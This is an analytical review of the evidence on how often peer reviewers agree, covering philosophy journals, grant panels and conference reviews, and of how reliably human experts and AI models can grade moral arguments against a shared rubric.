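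Differences in scores are also hard to interpret, because an English panel and a sociology panel could each apply its own discipline's standards consistently and still score the same article differently. Thelwall and colleagues suspect that independent assessors would agree less in the arts and humanities than in medicine and the physical sciences, but they can't confirm this with their data.

### Why philosophy journals' records can mislead

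Jonathan Weisberg analysed some of the referee recommendations at *Ergo*, a general philosophy journal, when he was one of its managing editors. *Does Referee Gender Make a Difference?* (Daily Nous, 2017) reported that women refereeing for *Ergo* recommended rejection or major revisions more often than men did. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09 when Weisberg combined rejection with major revisions, and 0.31 when he kept the four possible recommendations separate). These figures measure how severe referees were, not whether they agreed about particular papers.

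Measuring agreement from a philosophy journal's files is hard because the journal doesn't get two reports on every submission. Under Ergo's *Peer Review Policy*, an editor who thinks a paper has less than a 50% chance of acceptance rejects it without consulting referees (a desk rejection). About two thirds of submissions are desk-rejected. The editor should get at least two reports on each of the others, but if the first report is negative, may reject the paper without waiting for another.

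Other philosophy journals filter papers too, though not to the same extent. Lee and Schunn surveyed the editors of 25 general philosophy journals in 2009 and got 17 replies. Nearly all of these editors used desk rejection, at rates from 2% to 65%, averaging 22%. About 63% sometimes decided based on a single review. In the British Philosophical Association's *Journal Survey* of editors, 21% of the 38 journals that answered the question got at least one report on every submission.

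Desk rejection lowers the ICC by making the remaining papers more alike. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and referees would have an ICC of 0.33 if they read every submission. If an editor who could judge quality perfectly rejected the worst two thirds, their ICC on the rest would be only about 0.12. Real editors make mistakes, so some weak papers get through and the drop is smaller. If the editor were as reliable as one referee, the ICC would be about 0.28. Science journals also reject papers without review, so a fair comparison between fields would have to allow for how much each journal filters.

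Stopping after one negative report can do more damage. Suppose 100 papers go to two referees each, and each referee recommends rejecting 60. They agree on 64 papers, which gives a kappa of 0.25. Now suppose the editor rejects a paper whenever the first report is negative, without getting a second. The journal's files will contain pairs of reports for only 40 papers.

| | Two reports on every paper | Editor stops after a negative first report |
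|---|---|---|
| Papers with two reports | 100 | 40 |
| Both referees negative | 42 | 0 |
| Both referees positive | 22 | 22 |
| Referees split | 36 | 18 |
| Percent agreement | 64% | 55% |
| Chance agreement | 52% | 55% |
| Kappa | 0.25 | 0 |

The referees and their opinions haven't changed, but the comparison no longer includes the 42 papers they both disliked. Every remaining paper had a positive first report, so kappa must be zero.

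Real editors don't follow such a strict rule, so the distortion would be milder. But Lee and Schunn found other habits that cause distortion in the same direction. Some editors ask for a second report when the first is positive, or a third when the first two conflict. About 40% of editors never or rarely accept a paper with a negative review, while only 20% say they don't reject papers with a positive one. Editors therefore have less reason to seek a second opinion on a paper the first referee disliked.

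Authors' reports suggest that submissions often lack a second review. The American Philosophical Association (APA) collects authors' accounts of their experiences with journals. Its page for the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* lists 449 initial verdicts and an average of 1.5 reviewers per submission. If every submission had either one or two reviewers, half would have only one. The APA's pages show the same average for the *Journal of Philosophy*, but 2.2 for *Philosophy of Science*.

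These averages are rough because authors choose whether to contribute, and successful authors may be more eager to do so. The *Journal of Philosophy* page shows an acceptance rate of about 22%, while the editors who answered Lee and Schunn's follow-up survey reported accepting between 5% and 20% of submissions.

Changes in the recommendation form can also shift agreement. In 2024, *Ergo* stopped offering "major revisions", leaving only "accept", "minor revisions" and "reject" (Daily Nous, *Ergo Eliminates “Major Revisions” Option for Editors and Referees*, 2024). Ben Bradley, a managing editor, explained that the journal would now reject even very promising papers that needed a lot of work. Two referees who would once have split between rejection and major revisions may now both recommend rejection, so percent agreement could rise even if no referee's opinion of a paper has changed.

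One editor does report close agreement in philosophy. In *How to Read Rejection*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, a co-editor-in-chief of the society's journal says that its two chief editors decide separately which manuscripts to reject without review. The editor reports "a very high level of agreement" but doesn't give a number. Two editors who each rejected two thirds of submissions at random would agree on about 56% of them. These two also have similar ideas about what belongs in the journal, and it is probably easier to agree that a paper doesn't belong there than whether its argument succeeds.

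A journal could measure agreement cleanly by sending two referees each paper in a random sample of its submissions, including those its editors would normally reject without review.

### What humanities reviewers look for

Reviewers may disagree partly because their disciplines attach different meanings to criteria such as originality and significance. Lee notes that the sociologist Michèle Lamont found such differences when she interviewed people who had served on American funding panels in the humanities and social sciences.

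When panellists from the humanities called work original, they meant its approach 33% of the time, its material (such as a text or a set of photographs) 21% of the time and its method 4% of the time. Social scientists meant the approach 18% of the time, the material 6% and the method 27%. A humanities scholar might call a feminist reading of Albert Camus original because nobody had read him that way before, while a social scientist would be more likely to praise a clever research design.

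The interviews show a difference between disciplines, which doesn't imply that humanities scholars disagree more among themselves. If they share a taste for new approaches, that should help them agree with each other. But "approach" is a vague thing to assess, and two reviewers who both value new approaches could easily differ over whether a particular one is new or worth taking.

Panels that mix disciplines are an especially poor guide to how much philosophers agree with each other. According to Lee and Schunn, several panellists Lamont interviewed thought people from other fields had trouble evaluating philosophical work, or that philosophers considered these outsiders unqualified to evaluate it. Two philosophers might agree about a proposal that the rest of the panel couldn't understand.

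Philosophers seem to be harsher reviewers. Lee and Schunn had two people code the tone of 423 reviews of philosophy and psychology papers submitted to a cognitive science conference. Inflammatory comments appeared in 13% of the philosophy reviews and 7% of the psychology reviews, and the conference rejected about 41% of the philosophy papers and 20% of the psychology papers. The reliability of over 90% that Lee and Schunn report measures how well the two coders agreed about tone, not whether the reviewers agreed about the papers.

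Philosophy referees can appear to agree less just because they recommend rejection more often. If referees recommended rejection at those rates and had a kappa of 0.25 in both disciplines, they would agree on 64% of the philosophy papers and 76% of the psychology papers.

Philosophers can also agree for bad reasons. Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, study the journal *Mind* under two twentieth-century editors, G. E. Moore and Gilbert Ryle, and argue that Moore favoured one approach to philosophy over others. In their abstract, which Daily Nous posted in *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy*, they argue that such partisanship also affects peer review today. If they are right, philosophy referees may sometimes agree because they prefer the same approach.

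Agreement in philosophy depends partly on which referees an editor picks. In Lee and Schunn's survey, half the editors gave some thought to choosing reviewers who opposed the author's view, and 38% to choosing reviewers whose views differed from each other's. Agreement among people grading moral arguments would also depend partly on who was chosen. Two consequentialists might give nearly the same score to an argument about breaking promises, while a Kantian would score it very differently. A study that reports how well its graders agreed should therefore also report what moral theories they hold.

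Some philosophers think referees disagree most about whether arguments succeed, the part of refereeing most like grading an argument. In *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They’re Reviewing* (Daily Nous, 2023), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell complains that referees put too much weight on their own, often idiosyncratic, verdicts on whether arguments succeed. He offers no data, but he suggests a question that could produce some. Referees would say how cogent the paper's central arguments are and whether they expect most other experts to share that verdict. An editor with two reports on the same paper could then check whether referees know when their judgement is unusual.

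### Is there a gap?

The evidence doesn't show that humanities reviewers agree less than scientists do. The Australian figures show no gap, and they are the best available because they give the same kind of reliability for reviewers working for the same funder. But they group the humanities with the social sciences, which could hide low agreement in the humanities. The REF comparisons for history and English suggest a gap, but they rest on about 40 comparisons each and don't separate disagreement within a discipline from disagreement between disciplines.

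None of these sources gives a kappa or an ICC for two referees of the same philosophy paper. The best guess is therefore that a single philosophy reviewer is about as reliable as reviewers elsewhere, around 0.2 to 0.4, but a figure well below that range wouldn't be very surprising.

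## Does low agreement show that reviewers judge badly?

Low agreement shows that a single reviewer's score is a poor measure of whatever reviewers as a group recognise as quality. The reviewers may still be competent, because competent people can score the same paper differently for good reasons, and agreement also depends on which papers they read.

Some psychologists judge reviewers more harshly because they hold them to the standards for psychological tests. Lee reports that Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond (2008) called reviewers' failure to agree one of the most "damning" findings about peer review. These psychologists want a reliability of about 0.8, or even 0.9. Intelligence tests exceed 0.9 and personality tests exceed 0.7. The Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots, has a reliability of about 0.2, and the figure for single reviewers is often little higher.

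They reason that a test has to measure something. If two trained people score the same answers and their scores are barely related, the scores depend mostly on the scorer, so the test is invalid. Journal reviewers have an average reliability of 0.34, and by the Spearman–Brown formula, a journal would have to average eight reviewers' scores to reach 0.8.

This argument depends on quality being a single quantity that every reviewer is trying to estimate. Even if that is true, low agreement doesn't show that every reviewer judges badly. If reviewers' errors are unrelated, the correlation between two reviewers' scores equals the product of their correlations with true quality. A correlation of 0.34 could come from two mediocre reviewers, whose scores each correlate with quality at 0.58, or from an excellent reviewer at 0.90 and a poor one at 0.38.

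### When all the papers are good

Agreement falls when papers are similar in quality, even if reviewers are just as accurate. Suppose every score is two points too high or two points too low, with equal probability. Two reviewers of the same paper will give the same score half the time and differ by four points the other half, so the average gap is two points.

| True quality of the proposals (out of 10) | Variance in quality | Variance of reviewers' errors | Average gap between reviewers | ICC |
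|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 points | 0.56 |
| Equal numbers of 6 and 8 | 1 | 4 | 2 points | 0.20 |
| All 8 | 0 | 4 | 2 points | 0 |

Statisticians call this range restriction. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, measured its effect on 2,076 NIH applications of all levels of quality. Single-rater reliability was 0.34 for the full set but about zero among roughly the top-scoring 70%. The pattern was almost the same for 72 biomedical applications to another programme, where reliability for the full set was 0.37.

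This demonstration exaggerates the effect, because the top applications were picked using the same scores whose agreement was then measured. An application with one low score could reach the top group only if its other scores were high enough to compensate, so the selection itself created disagreement. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and have a reliability of 0.34 across all applications. If the top 70% are chosen by the average of three scores, the reliability of those same scores within that group is about 0.08. Scores from new reviewers reading the same applications would have a reliability of about 0.26.

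Pier and colleagues did use new reviewers, and found no agreement on 25 funded NIH applications. Erosheva and colleagues place those applications in roughly the top 18%. On the same assumptions, new reviewers of the top 18% would have a reliability of about 0.21 if the funder had selected applications by their average of three scores, and about 0.10 if it had identified the best applications perfectly. Pier's study was also small, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.14. Range restriction and a small sample can therefore plausibly explain the lack of agreement, provided the funder had selected fairly accurately.

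They can't explain why reliability is only 0.34 when reviewers see the full range. The variance in the applications' quality would have to be nearly eight times as large for a single reviewer to reach 0.8 with errors of the same size. Erosheva and colleagues describe agreement across the full range as good, but the figures above 0.6 that they cite are for the average of three reviewers.

### Perfect referees with a low kappa

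Many mathematicians believe that expert referees can always settle whether a proof is correct if they put in enough effort. Löwe (2022) used a simple model to show that kappa can't test this belief, because a referee's recommendation also reflects whether the paper seems interesting and suits the journal.

Suppose 20 out of 100 papers contain a fatal flaw and both referees catch every one. On the 80 sound papers, each referee recommends acceptance half the time, based only on personal taste. They will both accept 20 of these, both reject 20 and split on 40. Counting the flawed papers, they agree on 60%. Chance agreement is 52%, so kappa is 0.17, the same as the average Bornmann and colleagues found across journals.

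Now suppose that neither referee ever notices a flaw, but they have similar tastes. Each accepts half the papers, and they agree on 75% of them. Their kappa is 0.50, about three times that of the referees who never miss a flaw.

Geist and colleagues (2010) found higher kappas for conferences in mathematics and theoretical computer science than for journals in neuroscience and information science. Löwe suggests mathematicians' shared tastes may be the reason. A low kappa wouldn't refute the mathematicians' belief either, because a referee who could find an error may not have spent the time needed to check the proof.

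Löwe's model shows that a kappa for overall recommendations is the wrong evidence of whether reviewers judge badly, and that asking reviewers about soundness alone would be a better test. The model doesn't imply that real reviewers are good at finding errors.

The journal *PLOS ONE* comes close to this, since it tells reviewers to judge whether a paper is scientifically valid and to ignore its novelty and importance. In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) studied 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted there and found a reliability of only 0.19. They had randomly flipped 3% of the decisions to protect reviewers' privacy, but that would lower the figure only slightly. Some reviewers may have ignored the instructions, but if most followed them, different views of what is important can't be the main reason they disagreed.

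### Different readings of the same criteria

Reviewers may have good reasons to disagree even about soundness. An editor might send a paper to a statistician and a specialist in its subject. If the theory is good and the statistics are weak, the two should give different scores. As Lee points out, they have assessed different aspects of the paper, so they aren't really contradicting each other.

Lee's more ambitious argument draws on Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher of science. Kuhn observed that two scientists can agree that theories should be accurate and still disagree about which of two theories is more accurate, because they differ over which phenomena matter most. The definition of accuracy doesn't settle which phenomena those are. Lee argues that the criteria for peer review leave similar questions open. One reviewer might say a paper is not novel because its method is familiar, while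 another considers it novel because nobody has applied that method to this problem.

Both cases are legitimate disagreement, which arises when competent raters have defensible differences in expertise or in how they read the criteria. Noise, by contrast, is the part of a score that would change if the same reviewer read the same paper on another day.

Lee's best evidence that reviewers focus on different things comes from Fiske and Fogg (1990), who analysed more than 400 reviews of 153 manuscripts submitted to American Psychological Association journals. Two reviewers of the same manuscript rarely discussed the same critical point, even to disagree about it.

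Recent studies have found much the same. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used a language model to extract and match the problems that ICLR reviewers raised. From 2020 to 2025, each review raised about seven problems, and two reviews of the same paper shared about 0.5 on average. That average rose from 0.61 in 2026 to 1.10 in 2027, and much of the increase involved reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited.

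In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists check individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. About 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in the other's review. If you pair every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from the other, only about 3% of the pairs match, but this understates the overlap because most of those pairs could never match.

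The scientists judged most of the criticisms correct, including 92% of those from the reviewer they rated best on each paper and 79% of those from the one they rated worst. So reviewers were mostly raising different valid points rather than making different mistakes. When a second scientist checked 27 of the papers, the two agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86% of the time. Their kappa was only 0.28, but kappa tends to be low when almost all the criticisms are judged correct.

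But raising different valid points doesn't fully excuse giving different scores, because a score is supposed to cover the whole paper. If one reviewer finds a serious statistical error and the other recommends acceptance without checking the statistics, the second reviewer's score is too high, even if every point in both reports is true.

Reviewers also disagree about how much a problem matters. When two scientists in Kim and colleagues' study rated the significance of the same criticism on a three-level scale, they agreed 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31.

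### Scoring each criterion separately

Psychologists can answer Lee by proposing to score each criterion separately. If two reviewers disagree overall only because one cares more about originality and the other about method, their scores on each criterion should match. But the single-rater reliabilities that Lee collected for separate criteria are no better than those for overall scores.

| What reviewers assessed | Criterion | Reliability |
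|---|---|---|
| Australian Research Council proposals | Originality | 0.17 |
| | Methodology | 0.15 |
| | Scientific or theoretical merit | 0.16 |
| Educational psychology manuscripts | Significance | 0.12 |
| | Research design | 0.23 |
| | Clarity of the problem, hypothesis and assumptions | 0.22 |
| *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* manuscripts | Importance of the contribution | 0.28 |
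| | Design and analysis | 0.19 |

Reviewers disagreed about method roughly as much as about importance. Thelwall and Hołyst list an even lower figure from the journal *Social Work Research*, where reviewers' agreement on whether the statistics were correct was about zero, though the sample had at most 54 articles.

Lee thinks these results fit her account, since she expects reviewers to read each criterion differently. But careless or random scoring would also produce low reliability on every criterion, so these results aren't evidence for one explanation over the other.

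Narrower questions can produce much higher agreement. The nine judges of health sciences review articles had an ICC of 0.87 on whether an article reported its search methods, but only 0.40 on whether the data supported the conclusions, which is closer to what someone grading a moral argument has to decide. Splitting a vague criterion into factual questions raises agreement, but those questions may leave out the hard part of the judgment.

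Lee considers another way to defend the psychologists' standard, which is to measure agreement between editors. An editor may deliberately choose reviewers with different expertise, so perhaps only the editors' final decisions need to match. Lee found little or no research on agreement between editors. The NeurIPS experiments come fairly close to measuring it, since each committee combined several reviewers with an area chair. The kappa between committees was only about 0.34.

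*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes differences between grant reviewers as often systematic, because the reviewers emphasise different aspects of a proposal. Systematic differences aren't necessarily legitimate, though, since they can also arise when a reviewer always favours friends.

Teplitskiy and colleagues found favouritism of roughly this kind at *PLOS ONE*. On a scale from 1 to 4, reviewers scored a manuscript about 0.11 points higher for each step closer they were to its authors in a network of co-authors. Even co-authors of an author's co-authors, who had little to gain, were more generous than complete strangers. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore suspect that the favouritism came more from a shared school of thought than from friendship.

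That counts as legitimate disagreement if the school's views are defensible, but either way it explains little of the low agreement. A former co-author would score a paper only about 0.22 points higher than a stranger would, and most of the reviewers were strangers.

### Finding mistakes

Agreement might matter less if peer review has other aims than producing a score. Aczel et al. (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, say the purposes of peer review include correcting errors, supporting scientific integrity, and making publication and funding decisions more democratic. Wray (2025), in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat to the Effectiveness*, argues that critics have overemphasized agreement and that peer review is effective at finding mistakes.

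Peer review can catch most fatal errors even if reviewers often disagree, because an editor needs only one of them to notice a mistake. If two reviewers each catch half of all fatal errors, independently of each other, they catch 75% between them. On half of the flawed papers, only one reviewer will object.

However, low overlap also suggests that reviewers miss a lot. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one reviewer raised about 26% of the points another had raised. If every problem were equally easy to spot and reviewers worked independently, each reviewer would find about 26% of all the problems, and three reviewers together would miss about 41%. Serious errors are probably easier to spot than minor ones, so reviewers may miss a smaller share of the serious ones. But Thelwall and Hołyst note that if only one reviewer catches an issue, different reviewers could easily have missed it.

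In Peters and Ceci (1982), nine psychology journals each reviewed an article they had already published. Eight rejected the article, five of them over serious concerns about validity. Either the original reviewers had missed or excused serious problems, or the later reviewers saw problems that weren't there. Nine articles are too few to say how often this happens.

Wray's defence works better for the comments in a review than for its score. An author can benefit from correct objections without knowing how much weight each deserves. But someone choosing between 4 and 7 out of 10 for a moral argument has to weigh the objections, and competent reviewers often disagree about how much each one matters.

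### How much of the disagreement is legitimate?

Range restriction accounts for much of the difference between the near-zero results for funded NIH applications and the 0.34 for the full range, but for little of the gap between 0.34 and 0.8. Differing tastes about importance can lower agreement on overall recommendations, but they don't explain the 0.19 at *PLOS ONE* or the low agreement about method. Wray's argument doesn't explain the low figure, because it is about how much the figure matters. The rest is some mixture of legitimate disagreement, bias and noise, which studies that compare one score from each reviewer can't separate.

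Asking reviewers to score the same papers again would help separate stable differences in judgment from noise. Suppose two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.34, but each reviewer's scores correlate at 0.70 with their own scores a year later, once they have forgotten the first ones. Then 34% of the variation is judgment that the reviewers share, 36% is each reviewer's own stable view, and 30% is noise. Someone would still have to read the reviewers' reasons to decide how much of that 36% is defensible. Yetter Chappell's question on Daily Nous could provide a clue, since it also asks referees whether there is significant room for reasonable disagreement.

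Lee thinks reviewers can reasonably disagree during a scientific revolution, when each competing theory has its own successes and no available evidence or method can settle which successes matter most. She considers it an open question whether they can in calmer periods, and she doesn't claim that most of their disagreement is reasonable. Moral philosophy has had rival theories for centuries, so it seems closer to a scientific revolution, and more of the disagreement between its experts may be reasonable. That should matter less when they grade how well someone supports a conclusion than when they judge the conclusion itself.

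Lee also grants that even if every disagreement were reasonable, whether a paper is accepted would still depend on which reviewers it happened to get. She describes two partial safeguards. Philosophy and psychology have many leading journals, so an unlucky author can try another one. Physics and astronomy have few, but these accept 75–90% of submissions, so bad luck does less harm. An argument scored once by one grader has neither safeguard, so its score could depend heavily on who reads it, even if all the available graders are competent.

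## How reliable could expert grading of moral arguments become?

A single grader can probably score moral arguments more reliably than a single referee scores papers, if the graders share a detailed rubric and the arguments vary a lot in quality. It is hard to say how much more reliably, because the best direct evidence comes from a few people who wrote their own rubric and worked closely together, and most of the other evidence comes from tasks that only resemble grading moral arguments.

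### How grading an argument differs from refereeing a paper

The most obvious difference is length. Two referees of the same paper often write about different parts of it. A 300-word argument has much less to overlook, so two graders should notice more of the same problems.

So far, though, reviewers haven't reliably agreed more about shorter texts. Bornmann and colleagues found no detectable difference in agreement between reviews of full papers and of abstracts. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), evaluators scored the quality of reviews, which are far shorter than papers. They disagreed 28–32% of the time, about as often as NeurIPS reviewers disagree about papers.

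Pairs of editors at the medical journal *BMJ* agreed fairly well when they used a shared scoring instrument to rate doctoral students' review reports (*Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality*). The three pairings had weighted kappas of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.53. This is one of the closest parallels to grading moral arguments, since the editors were scoring short pieces of critical reasoning against common criteria.

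Graders of arguments can also ignore novelty and whether a text suits a particular journal, which should help, but probably not much. Reviewers for *SciPost Physics* agreed about as poorly on rigour as on originality, and reliability was only 0.19 at *PLOS ONE*, which tells reviewers to disregard novelty.

Graders of moral arguments could agree more or less than peer reviewers do, depending on how much the arguments vary in quality. Editors turn away many weak papers before a referee sees them, while someone assembling arguments to grade can include terrible ones. If graders have a reliability of 0.60 on a varied batch and their errors stay the same size, reliability falls to 0.43 on a batch with half the variance in quality and to 0.27 on one with a quarter. Answers from several leading AI systems might be that uniform, in which case a figure from a varied batch wouldn't apply to them.

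Moral arguments have a disadvantage too, because they often contain little that a grader can look up. The nine judges of health sciences articles agreed very well on whether an article reported its search methods. But if an argument depends on whether it would be wrong to push one man off a bridge to save five others, graders with different intuitions may score it differently however carefully they read it.

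### The closest direct evidence

Cooper and colleagues collected 951 critiques of 442 texts, on subjects including ethics, politics, decision theory and AI safety. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, each made up of seven scores from 0 to 1:

- centrality: how much the original position depends on the claims under attack
- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims
- correctness: how much of what the critique says is true
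- clarity: how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning
- dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing to the criticism
- single issue: whether it sticks to one objection
- overall: how good it is, all things considered

The bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument shows that a critique can be central but weak. It claims that the premise about her beliefs already contains an "ought". All three raters gave it 1 for centrality, since the argument would fail if that were true, but they gave it only 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength because the claim is false.

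The rubric is long and covers many awkward cases. When a position is ambiguous, raters should mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. An appeal to authority earns no credit for strength, and a critique consisting only of "the position does not justify its claims" should generally get zero.

Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the ratings, about 65%, so most of the dataset reflects one person's judgment. She and Caspar Oesterheld both rated 209 critiques, initially without seeing each other's scores. Their weighted average scores, in which the overall score counts for half, differed by 0.139 on average. Cooper's differed by an average of 0.159 from Alexander Kastner's and 0.151 from Chi Nguyen's.

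Cooper and colleagues don't report an ICC or a kappa, so these gaps can't be compared directly with the figures for peer review, but they can be roughly converted. A judge that scored at random had a ranking loss of 0.173 on the dataset. It gets half the comparisons wrong, so Cooper's overall scores for two critiques of the same position must differ by about 0.35 on average.

Her overall score and Oesterheld's for the same critique can't differ by more than about 0.28 on average, since a gap that large would account for the entire 0.139. If the differences follow a bell curve, then:

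reliability ≈ 1 − (gap between raters / gap between critiques)²

That gives a reliability of at least 0.35, even if all the disagreement was in the overall score. If the gap in overall scores was 0.20, leaving an average gap of about 0.08 on the other scores, reliability would be about 0.67. It could be lower if a few very large disagreements made up much of the average. The critiques that both people rated may also be more or less varied than the rest.

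The conditions were also unusually favourable to agreement. Four of the six raters co-wrote the paper, and they had talked through many of their disagreements. The critiques also differ in ways that have little to do with reasoning. Long critiques that the team wrote are almost always strong, while AI-written ones are disproportionately weak. The software hid each critique's source, except for some early ratings, but raters could often guess it. Two raters might therefore agree partly because both recognised the writing style.

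### What the raters disagreed about

Cooper and colleagues also ran a more careful test on 52 critiques. Four people scored all of them and two others scored some. They then spent seven or eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences, with instructions not to change a score just because others disagreed.

Their final scores were close together. On the same weighted scale as before, each person's final scores were on average 0.058 to 0.069 away from the group's final average, compared with 0.081 to 0.127 for their initial scores.

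Graders may achieve much of this without a meeting, by rechecking their own scores. Cooper rechecked most of hers before she saw anyone else's, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best model judges' ratings while rechecking, but felt that they helped little compared with the rechecking itself. The final average includes her own final scores, so the improvement would probably be smaller if measured against an outside group's average. Still, it suggests that some of the initial disagreement came from slips.

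Other disagreements were more reasonable. Raters often interpreted a text differently, or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. For instance, one text argued that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relied on the view that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for some particular person. Many people find that view intuitive, but it faces well-known objections. A rater who takes the critique at face value will score it higher than one who considers those objections, and both approaches are defensible. A rubric could settle this by stating how much background knowledge graders should bring to a text.

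Short texts are especially prone to this problem because they leave much unsaid. Cooper and colleagues expect arguments to be easier to evaluate when the text gives more context, so graders may not agree most about the shortest arguments.

Adding more scores to a rubric doesn't always help either. Suppose a critique says that approval voting fails an extremely important test, but the test is trivial. Raters could score the critique as a weak attack on a central claim (that approval voting is good) or a strong attack on a peripheral one (that approval voting passes the test). This ambiguity came up so often that the raters stopped trying to reconcile their separate scores for strength and centrality.

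They also could not always give a concrete reason when two strength scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 differed by less than 0.3. Differences near the ends of the scale, such as 0.01 against 0.1, usually had a clear cause. So graders may be able to identify very good and very bad arguments but be unreliable on those in between.

Disagreement about moral and philosophical conclusions interfered with grading less than one might expect. In one case, raters held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct but largely agreed on how strong the critique was. That is what should happen if people can grade an argument separately from its conclusion.

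Three large disagreements remained after the meetings, and at least two of them concerned political morality. One was over a critique based on the claim that a person can be unfree even if nobody has interfered with them. Its example was that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. The raters gave it overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 because they disagreed about how compelling this comparison is. Another was over a critique of forced ethnic mixing in housing, based on people's right to choose where they live. Its scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing such a policy would already have taken that right into account.

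Two examples aren't enough to show that moral arguments are harder to grade than other philosophical arguments. But appeals to intuition are common in ethics, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their own intuitions influenced how they scored arguments that make such appeals.

### How models scored on the same critiques

GPT-5, the best model that Cooper and colleagues tested, was further from Cooper's ratings than any of the three human raters were. The paper is dated September 2025, so the models it tested are more than a year old.

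| Critiques rated by Cooper and | Number | Human rater's average gap from Cooper | GPT-5's average gap from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

On the 52 critiques in the more careful test, GPT-5's scores were further from the final average (0.169) than any human grader's initial scores (at most 0.127).

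GPT-5 did better at ranking critiques of the same position. Its weighted error was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random scoring, so it got about 77% of comparisons right if larger differences in quality count for more. The error was 0.083 for OpenAI's o3-pro and 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1. Two small models did no better than chance.

Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that models learn this kind of reasoning mainly from mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't transfer well to philosophy.

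One of Claude Opus 4's biggest mistakes was on the bad Aunt Dahlia critique, which it called excellent and scored 0.9 overall. No human rater scored it above 0.05. The model noted that the premise only describes what someone believes, but still accepted the objection.

### Essay marking and other argument datasets

Marking student essays is a more familiar version of the same job. Lee cites a textbook figure of about 0.6 for the reliability of essay marking, well above the average of 0.34 for journal reviewers. At 0.6, if one marker puts an essay in the top half, a second marker will do the same about 70% of the time, compared with 61% at 0.34. Essays probably vary more in quality than journal submissions do, which may explain some of the difference.

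Computer scientists have built many datasets in which people rate the quality of arguments. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 of them and described agreement between raters as "generally moderate". Dataset creators usually attribute the disagreement to the subjectivity of the task.

Most of these ratings are weak evidence of what experts could achieve. Only 13 of the datasets relied entirely on in-house experts, while 27 used crowd workers. Many also cover persuasiveness, which depends on the audience as well as the reasoning. Three datasets excluded raters who were inconsistent with the others, which raises agreement without improving anyone's judgment. Only 24 of the datasets include each rater's individual scores, so nobody else can recalculate agreement for most of them.

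### Can training make graders agree?

Training can teach people what the points on a scale mean. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch or not watch an 11-minute video about the NIH's nine-point scale. The professors then read four short descriptions, such as "strong but has numerous minor weaknesses", and chose a score for each. Those who had watched the video chose the official score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. Agreement among the professors (ICC) was 0.89 with the video and 0.61 without it.

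But the professors in this experiment scored descriptions taken word for word from the NIH's scoring guide, not actual proposals, so they didn't have to decide whether a weakness was minor. That decision is the hard part of grading an argument, and Sattler and colleagues call their results a best case.

Results from real proposals are much less encouraging. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial with 42 reviewers at the Foundation Dam in Norway. One group received detailed reports comparing their scoring with the committee's, and the other received only general information about the committee's scores. Afterwards, pairs of reviewers in both groups still differed by almost two points on a ten-point scale.

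The ICC for the average of two reviewers ranged from 0.28 to 0.40 across both groups and both years, which is equivalent to 0.16 to 0.25 for one reviewer. The reviewers had scored each proposal on the same 13 criteria before giving an overall score, so a shared list of criteria is not enough to produce agreement, at least when it includes criteria like originality and feasibility. Agreement rose slightly in both groups, and the trial had no group without feedback, so it can't rule out that general feedback helps a little.

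Training reviewers may also do little or nothing to improve the quality of their reviews. *Reviewer training for improving grant and journal peer review* (Hesselberg, Dalsbø and colleagues, 2023) reports this finding from a review of ten randomised trials.

More intensive training may work better. Before the UK's 2014 research assessment, panels practised scoring the impact of research on society, a criterion most assessors had never used. They scored examples and argued about where their scores differed, and officials told them what each score meant. In interviews afterwards, nearly all of the medical and life sciences assessors who took part said they felt more confident, and one recalled the panel's scores moving much closer together. Some also said they had simply followed the officials' instructions.

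The value of this kind of agreement depends on the instructions graders are given. Training philosophers to give appeals to intuition very little weight could make them agree more, but moral philosophers disagree about how much weight intuitions deserve.

### Does discussion bring different panels together?

*'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment behind the NIH figures from Carnes and Pier. Four panels, with 42 reviewers in total, met to score applications from the same set of 25, and agreement rose within panels but not between them.

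Three reviewers in each panel read an application in advance, and the panel then discussed only the half of applications with the best initial scores. Krippendorff's alpha for the reviewers within a panel rose from 0.09 to 0.55 after discussion, and to 0.67 once the other panel members had added their scores. Over the same two steps, alpha between panels fell from 0.23 to 0.10 and then to −0.05.

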